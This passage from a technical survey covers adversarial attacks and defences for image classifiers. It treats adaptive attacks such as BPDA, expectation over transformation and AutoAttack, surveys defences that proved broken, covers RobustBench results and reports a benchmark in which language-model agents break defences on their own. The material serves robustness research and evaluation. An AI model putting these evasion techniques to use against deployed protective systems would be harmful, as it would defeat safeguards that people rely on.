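| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM | 99.06% | 99.16% |
| Shaham and colleagues | MNIST | One step | 99.09% | 99.33% |
| Shaham and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | One step | 90.79% | 91.36% |
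| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | One step | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | PGD | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 95.2% | 87.3% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet because it acts as a regulariser. Regularisers help when a network fits its training data too closely, as happens with small datasets. Networks of the time still made many errors on the ImageNet training set, and a further constraint could raise those errors more than it improved generalisation. This explanation does not fully account for the results on CIFAR-10, where one-step training raised clean accuracy slightly and PGD training lowered it by eight points. The two studies used different networks and budgets, but a stronger training attack also makes the network's task harder. Adversarial training thus improved accuracy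 on clean data, its original purpose, only with small datasets and weak attacks.

Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and later attacks somewhat lowered the accuracy of both. In late 2018, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* described adversarial training as the best defence available and credited the multi-step version with avoiding gradient masking. Robey, Latorre and colleagues have since questioned the formulation itself. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), they argue that methods built on a single loss, which the attacker raises and the classifier lowers, have not delivered enough robustness and are prone to robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on new data declines as training goes on.

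## Tests by attackers who know the defence

An attack on a classifier can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget or because the attack failed to find one, and the measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases. A badly chosen attack can make a defenceless network look nearly perfect, as happened with the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Researchers therefore test a defence with adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of how that defence works.

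Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore advises the people who built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. Running well-known attacks with default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those settings on earlier defences. The guide also tells defenders to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence may keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot work it out by submitting inputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it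 by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

Attackers must stay within the threat model that the defence states. A perturbation larger than the model allows may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim of robustness. Defenders must not set a low limit on the attacker's computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a classifier that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

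Worst-case tests are also useful when nobody is attacking a system. If it fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

### Building an attack against a particular defence

To build an adaptive attack, testers usually start by looking for whatever stops gradient descent from working. Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design rather than from what the network learns during one-step training. Testers should be suspicious of results that a properly working attack could not produce, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or random sampling finding adversarial examples where PGD finds none. A larger perturbation budget should also lower accuracy noticeably, and an unlimited one should bring it to zero.

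Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these five checks do not catch every case of gradient obfuscation. Other researchers had mistakenly begun to treat passing all five as proof that gradients were sound.

A common obstacle is a processing step with no useful slope, such as JPEG compression or rounding. Write the defended classifier as f(g(x)), where g is that step and f is an ordinary network. If g changes its input only a little, an attacker can pretend during backpropagation that g is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

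$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Athalye and colleagues call the general technique backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the true defence on the forward pass and replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient.

Suppose the logistic classifier from the worked example first rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1. Rounding is constant between its jumps, so at x = (1, 0.5, 0.2) every entry of the gradient is zero and FGSM returns x unchanged. If the attacker instead computes the gradient as though rounding were the identity function, its signs are again (−1, +1, −1), and FGSM moves x to (0.8, 0.7, 0). Rounding does not change that point, so its score is −0.5, the same as without the defence.

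BPDA's stand-in has to resemble the step it replaces. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that BPDA works well against blurring and JPEG compression because their output stays close to their input. It works much less well against diffusion purifiers, which clean the input with an image-generating network and considerably alter even unperturbed images.

Randomness is another obstacle, because the gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to compute the gradients g₁, …, g_n for n separate draws and use their average in place of a single one:

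$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

One defence, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random units in each layer. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had judged an attack over many random draws computationally impossible, but EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

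Some defences run an optimisation loop to make each input image more typical, and differentiating through the loop makes the gradient vanish or explode. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by writing the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

The loss can also fail. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the input is

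$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where zᵢ is the score for class i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the true class has a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds all the others to zero, every term is zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing a single prediction. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed a loss that is immune to such rescaling, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

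$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The DLR loss divides the true class's lead over its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by the same factor doesn't change the loss. For one CIFAR-10 network, an attack on cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, while a targeted DLR attack reduced it to 41.16%.

If the defence includes a detector, the attacker must also evade it and choose how much weight to give evasion. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) describes a defence that uses a probe to flag suspicious inputs to CLIP, a network that matches images with text. On ImageNet, an attack that ignored the probe (a weight of 0) left accuracy at 39.6%. A weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 raised it again to 34.7%, because the attack then gave too little weight to causing errors. A tester who tried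 only weights of 0 and 1 would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least 7.5 percentage points.

Restarting from different random points reduces the risk that one search gets stuck. As a last check, a tester can use an attack without gradients, which makes random changes to the input and keeps those that reduce the true class's lead. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found such attacks useful against defences like k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input alters which outputs are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient gives little information. Tramèr and colleagues also recommend starting with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and adding complications only when it fails, since a simple attack is easier to debug.

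### Two surveys of broken defences

ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine papers that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Athalye and colleagues applied their techniques to all nine, one of which offered a method of detecting adversarial examples rather than a defence.

| Method | Obstacle to gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
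|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Step without a slope | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Step without a slope, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Step without a slope | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very deep computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
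| Defense-GAN | Very deep computation | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The other two, whose claimed robustness they could not reduce, were both forms of adversarial training. The claims for the cascade version, which takes some of its training examples from an earlier network, were already modest. Its accuracy was 15% at an L∞ budget of 0.015, about half the usual 8/255, while the network of Mądry and colleagues was over 70% accurate at the same budget.

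Adding another defence to adversarial training did not help and could make the network less robust. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. They had trained the network against a weak attack designed for the encoded inputs, so it was never trained on strong perturbations. Their own results suggested a problem, because adversarial examples made for another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack could.

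Defenders responded with more adaptive evaluations, which according to Tramèr and colleagues appeared in almost no defence papers in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then examined thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks on almost all of them, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every one using existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had maximised a loss whose highest value did not correspond to a misclassification, so even a perfect search could fail.

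Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. However, they fixed the selection before seeing the results and included only peer-reviewed work. The 2018 survey is better evidence about frequency because it covered every eligible paper at one conference. The 2020 attacks also succeeded against a variant of adversarial training, called asymmetrical adversarial training, and many defences that combined adversarial training with another method were less robust than adversarial training alone.

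### AutoAttack and the case for a minimum test

Attacks made by hand take expert work and are hard to compare across papers. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without adjusting settings, and combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far.
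2. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a version of the DLR loss, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into another class, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It also tries nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, looks only at the scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

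The first three take 100 steps per run. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 classifiers without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 classifiers and thirty points for eight. The suite needed several kinds of attack. On one network, APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48%, but targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to zero. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB did not lower accuracy and Square Attack alone reduced it to 20.44%, but the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50% because they succeeded on different images.

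The network that Mądry and colleagues released lost only three points, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Several variants of adversarial training lost much more. Bilateral adversarial training fell from 58.6% to 29.35%, and a variant based on feature scattering fell from 60.6% to 36.64%. Knowing that a defence uses adversarial training is therefore little help in judging how far to trust its reported figure.

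RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers, lists AutoAttack results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Four published defences near the bottom have accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%, about the same as an ordinary network. The original papers had reported 32.32% for the defence that scored 0.28% and 15.5% for the one that scored 0.26%.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and the RobustBench leaderboard shows that other attacks can lower accuracy further. Beside the AutoAttack figure, it lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, one restart of APGD-CE and 30 of Square Attack reduced accuracy from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40%. Three other entries add a component to an adversarially trained network. Two use MeanSparse, which inserts an operator that makes the network's internal features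 sparser, and the third uses Stable Neural ODE, which adds a block based on differential equations.

| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

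Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to improve on the original network by one to five points. Testers then used BPDA against MeanSparse, and attacked Stable Neural ODE with adversarial examples made for the original network. In all three cases, the measured accuracy fell below the original network's. The components had apparently obstructed the attack without making the classifier more robust. Later work has tried to strengthen the standard suite. For instance, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a program to choose the combination of attacks. But any suite fixed in advance can miss an obstacle its designers did not foresee.

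### Recent defences under stronger attacks

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence published in 2024, raised hopes of robustness without adversarial training. It feeds the network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers. It then combines them with an operation called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and keeps the third-highest for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reproduced its result under AutoAttack, an accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10. They then built a stronger attack in stages. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Computing the perturbations on a copy that used a plain average instead of CrossMax reduced it to 32.6%, and also averaging over the defence's randomness reduced it to 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different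 loss brought it down to 11.3%. They used only 100 test images, but a drop of fifty points is far too large to be sampling error.

They also tested the original attack. The test retrains the classifier's last layer so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack finds it. The defence's original attack succeeded only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real classifier were weak evidence that the classifier was robust. The defence's designers had also argued that the classifier was robust because large perturbations aimed at a class such as "cat" produced cat-like features, as they do for many robust networks. Zhang and colleagues showed that a network can have this property and still have very little robustness.

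Attackers also make mistakes. A bug in the first version of this re-test allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, and one of the defence's designers found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the perturbed images and checking them with a separate program. Because tests of attacks have often been flawed, the AttackBench project, described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), ranks attack implementations by how well they reveal a model's worst case.

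Diffusion purifiers have followed a similar course. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and ideally the perturbation, before classification. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients. Computing exact gradients requires a lot of memory because purification takes dozens of steps. *ADBM* (2024) recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them and averaged over the purifier's randomness. With 100 purification steps, it measured DiffPure's robust accuracy at between 41% and 46%.

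*DiffBreak* argues that even a test with correct gradients is too lenient if it purifies each image only once, because a real attacker could resubmit the same image until one of the random purifications fails. The apparent robustness collapsed under a test that allowed for this. *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% robust accuracy for two standard purifiers under *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes to the image. That attack limits how different the image looks rather than the usual norm, so this result does not refute the 70.64%, which concerned a different threat model.

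### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single procedure fits every defence. An AI agent can in principle read the code and adapt the attack, as a human expert does. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to measure how well agents do this. They selected 211 varied image defences with public code from more than 600,000 papers, but could get the code to run for only 46 of the papers. These yielded 51 implementations, and they added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent is counted as breaking a defence if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy.

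Their agent has four steps: run the defended classifier, make it differentiable, attack it with FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 research implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a success rate of 21%. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of the research implementations but 75% of the simplified versions. Old software was one difficulty, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. The agent also never found a correct fix for obfuscated gradients that pointed in useless directions, although finding such fixes is the central task of an adaptive attack.

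Scores rose within months. In the version presented at the 2025 ICML conference, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the simplified ones, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87%. These scores come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A perfect score may not be possible, because some of the defences may be robust at this threshold. Even AutoAttack does not break the network of Mądry and colleagues by this rule, since the network keeps 44.04% accuracy, just above half its clean accuracy (43.57%). Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful attack on the benchmark does not prove that the defence itself is broken, because they may have run a simplified version or used poor settings.

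### Surviving attacks and certified robustness

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues wrote that all defences judged only by attacks had ended up broken, except those based on adversarial training. The long record of failed attempts to break adversarial training with PGD is good evidence for it. Despite years of attention from specialists, the measured robust accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues has dropped only slightly, so a sudden collapse is unlikely. This evidence is not proof, because attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The true figure for that network could be anywhere from 0 to 44.04%.

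Certified defences supply the missing lower bound on robust accuracy. Some calculate a limit on how far any allowed perturbation could move an image's scores, and certify the image if the correct class must stay ahead. Randomised smoothing, which averages over noisy copies of the image, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. RobustBench includes one network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack result of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, compared with 87.14% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. On MNIST the loss of accuracy is small. Croce and Hein found that the network most resistant to their attacks was one trained for certification, with 93.32% proven and 93.96% measured. But a certificate covers only the perturbations in its threat model. *Advances in adversarial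 attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the certified norm but that people do not notice, and obtains a valid-looking certificate for the wrong class.

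## Benchmark experiments on images

Attacks can expose a false claim of robustness, but measuring how much robustness a change in training adds requires comparing networks that differ only in that change. *MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of training ResNet-18, a small network design, by running AutoAttack on each version at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The experiments used CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has equally small photographs in 100 classes; and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

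| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nominal | 94.52% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 84.16% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nominal | 74.15% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 54.94% | 21.04% |
| SVHN | Nominal | 95.72% | 0.10% |
| SVHN | PGD | 92.23% | 41.76% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 21% and 46%, and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 19 points. The trade-off was worst on CIFAR-100, where the network lost almost as many points of clean accuracy as it gained in robust accuracy. For each run, Mahdi and colleagues kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best against PGD on the test images. Choosing checkpoints this way makes their robust accuracy figures slightly too high, but the bias is tiny compared with these differences.

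### Progress on RobustBench

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench uses the same budget. Most of its entries are WideResNets, convolutional networks whose names give the number of layers and a multiplier for their width. The table lists entries from the network of Mądry and colleagues to the one that ranked first in April 2026. The last column gives clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the share of images that a network classifies correctly when they are clean but not when they are perturbed.

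| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84 |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.23 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% | 22.64 |
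| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |

Robust accuracy rose by 30 points in six years, with 22 of those points gained by 2021, and clean accuracy rose too. The 2024 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. At least one later network beats it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy, although the leaderboard did not list this network in April 2026. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a convolutional network starts from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

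CIFAR-100 is much harder, since it spreads the same number of training images over ten times as many classes. The best entry on its RobustBench leaderboard has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy, while Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean. On ImageNet, researchers usually test with perturbations of up to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy at that limit, 11.4 points above the previous record, using a network of a billion weights trained on more than a billion images from the web. This result can't be compared directly with the best one on CIFAR-10, because the perturbations are smaller and the task is different.

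Robustness papers seldom report how accurate the same network would have been with nominal training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, looked up that figure for 184 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models. When compared with published results for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The nominal figures come from other projects with their own training recipes, so this comparison is less controlled than that of Mahdi and colleagues, but it covers many more networks. Only two models were more accurate than their nominal counterparts, each by 0.4 points.

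### The TRADES loss

A classifier can fail on an image in two ways. It may be wrong already, or it may be right on the original and wrong on some allowed perturbation x′. Because x itself counts as an allowed input, the two cases together make up all robust errors:

$$\Pr[\text{robust error}] = \Pr[f(x)\neq y] + \Pr[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x')\neq y \text{ for some allowed } x']$$

Here f(x) is the predicted class. The first term on the right is the natural error. The second is the boundary error, which counts correctly classified images that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has a robust error of 26.29%, made up of 6.32% natural error and 19.97% boundary error. The 2018 network had 12.86% natural error and 43.10% boundary error, so both have roughly halved since then. The boundary figures may be too low because an attack can miss adversarial examples.

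TRADES, a loss from 2019, has one term for each kind of error. In the form that Mahdi and colleagues give, it is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where L is the cross-entropy on the clean image and p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they move apart. PGD searches for the x′ with the largest divergence, and the constant β sets how much that divergence counts. The second term never uses the true label. It pushes the network to give the same answer on x and x′, and the first term pushes that answer to be right.

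In the logistic example from the beginning, the attack lowered the probability of the true class from 0.668 to 0.378. The divergence between those predictions is 0.172. With β = 5 the TRADES loss is 0.403 + 5 × 0.172, or about 1.26, and two thirds of it comes from the divergence term.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Mahdi and colleagues measured 48.84% robust accuracy with TRADES and 45.83% with PGD training, though clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower with TRADES. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar gain on a WideResNet-28-10, from 51.80% to 54.08%, in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. On the leaderboard, the TRADES network scores nine points higher than the 2018 network, which has the same architecture, so most of that difference must come from something other than TRADES, such as the length of training.

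A larger β does not always increase robustness. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6 for their transformer, robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69% and clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07%. They note that earlier work found 5 to be the best value for WideResNets.

### Separating the causes

Successive record-holding models usually differ in several ways at once, but the comparisons below come closer to changing one thing at a time. One of the changes is the use of generated images, which come from a diffusion model that turns random noise into new pictures resembling those in the dataset. Another is weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights during training and uses that average for testing.

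| Change | Setting | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES in place of PGD training | ResNet-18 | 45.83% | 48.84% | Mahdi and colleagues |
| Additional photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | RobustBench |
| Share of generated images from 0 to 90% | Small vision transformer | 56.85% | 73.77% | Wu and colleagues |
| 36 million to 267 million weights | 100 million generated images | 63.38% | 66.10% | RobustBench |
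| Weight averaging | WideResNet-28-10 | 53.98% | 55.91% | Lee and colleagues |
| Small vision transformer in place of WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.31% | Wu and colleagues |

Adding training images, real or generated, made the largest difference, but the 17-point gain in the third row probably overstates the effect. Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through a dataset of 50,000 images) and tested the final weights. Without generated images, the network saw the same photographs 1,000 times, which made overfitting likely. They also used 40-step PGD for this comparison, a weaker test than AutoAttack.

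With enough generated images, real photographs are almost unnecessary. In the same experiment, training on generated images alone gave 73.56%, 0.2 points below the best mixture of real and generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a network trained only on generated images. Better images help more than extra ones. On a WideResNet-28-10, 100 million images from an older generator gave 63.38%, and 20 million from a better one gave 67.31%, although the two networks also differed in other training settings.

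Larger networks are more robust, but the gains shrink as size increases. With 100 million generated images, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18, a small network, 63.38% for a WideResNet with 36 million weights, and 66.10% for one with 267 million. The architecture itself seems to matter less on CIFAR-10. The small transformer beat the large WideResNet by 0.6 points with a third as many weights, but Wu and colleagues had also tuned β and other settings for it and used a different optimiser. When tested separately, the optimiser raised a WideResNet's robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. Longer training had a larger effect, raising a larger transformer's robust accuracy from 72.17% after 2,000 epochs to 74.97% after 10,000.

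Architecture may matter more on ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) report in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that small changes to the network and training scheme significantly affected robustness, especially using a few convolutions instead of the layer that cuts the image into patches.

### A projected limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more data and larger networks would eventually solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

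$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. In this version, B and E also depend on image quality, measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is zero when the two match. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. With perfect images, E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

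Getting close to the limit would be impractical. They estimate that human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, about a billionth as many.

The formula passed a test within the range of the experiments. It implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million weights on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

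The evidence for the projected limit is much weaker, because the projection extrapolates across many orders of magnitude. The limit also depends on the choice of formula. One of the three fits was a plain power law, which has no constant E and so no limit. For one image generator, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 that the other two fits give. The measurements therefore do not settle whether progress stops or continues very slowly. They also cover only one family of networks trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' transformer later surpassed the 2024 record with fewer and lower-quality generated images.

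Bartoldson and colleagues then looked for a reason a limit might exist. AutoAttack had made their best network misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the perturbed versions of these images and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. The people were right on about 64% of the perturbed images and GPT-4 on 44%. If people would also have recognised the 7,371 perturbed images that the network got right, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the projected limit.

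Some perturbed images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly or one did with high confidence, and 727 images failed this test. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, so an image labelled "horse" might now show another animal. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

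The result undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what an image shows, but it is less convincing as a measurement of human robustness. All three participants were co-authors of the study, and they also made mistakes on the unperturbed images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often. The close match between 90.46% and the fitted limit could well be a coincidence.

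### Robust overfitting and hard examples

Training schedules usually lower the learning rate sharply near the end. This does little harm to accuracy on new images in nominal training, but in adversarial training robust accuracy then declines on test images while it keeps rising on the training images. This is the robust overfitting that Robey, Latorre and colleagues counted against the usual min-max formulation. Mahdi and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Rice, Wong and Kolter with drawing attention to the problem. The simplest remedy is early stopping, or testing checkpoints against PGD during training and keeping the most robust one. RobustBench lists a network from the 2020 paper at 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly above the TRADES network, which is half as wide.

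Lee and colleagues traced the decline to particular images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest images and fall on the test set, while little changed for the easiest images. The effect grew with the perturbation budget.

They then retrained without the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the dataset, which raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and left clean accuracy about the same.

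Lee and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained network can fit the hard images only by memorising them. In one experiment, a network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images if it had trained on them and 0% if it had not. A second experiment is more persuasive, because the images in the first had been picked for being difficult to classify. After nominal training on only the 10,000 hardest images, clean accuracy on the test set was 77.60%, close to the 78.46% from training on the 10,000 easiest. After adversarial training on the same hard images, robust accuracy was 8.68%, worse than guessing among ten classes, compared with 39.56% for the easy ones. The hard images evidently contain patterns that help an ordinary classifier, but few that remain useful when images are perturbed.

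Discarding them wastes the clean accuracy they provide. Lee and colleagues instead adapted label smoothing, which replaces a label of "certainly a cat" with, for example, 90% cat and the rest spread over the other classes. Their version smooths a label more strongly the harder the image is:

| Dataset | PGD training, robust | With difficulty-based smoothing, robust | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
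| CIFAR-10 | 51.80% | 54.03% | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.36% | 29.33% | +0.07 |
| SVHN | 35.20% | 42.01% | −0.02 |

Smoothing all labels equally, with the same average strength, raised the CIFAR-10 figure to only 51.99%. In the same set of experiments, three earlier remedies for robust overfitting reached between 52.84% and 53.49%. The new remedy reached 53.98%, or 55.91% with weight averaging added.

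Mahdi and colleagues propose that networks also forget. As the decision boundary moves to accommodate the latest adversarial examples, it may expose the network again to those from the epoch before. Their method, MemLoss, stores each image's previous adversarial example x″ and adds a term to the TRADES loss:

$$\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x'')\big)$$

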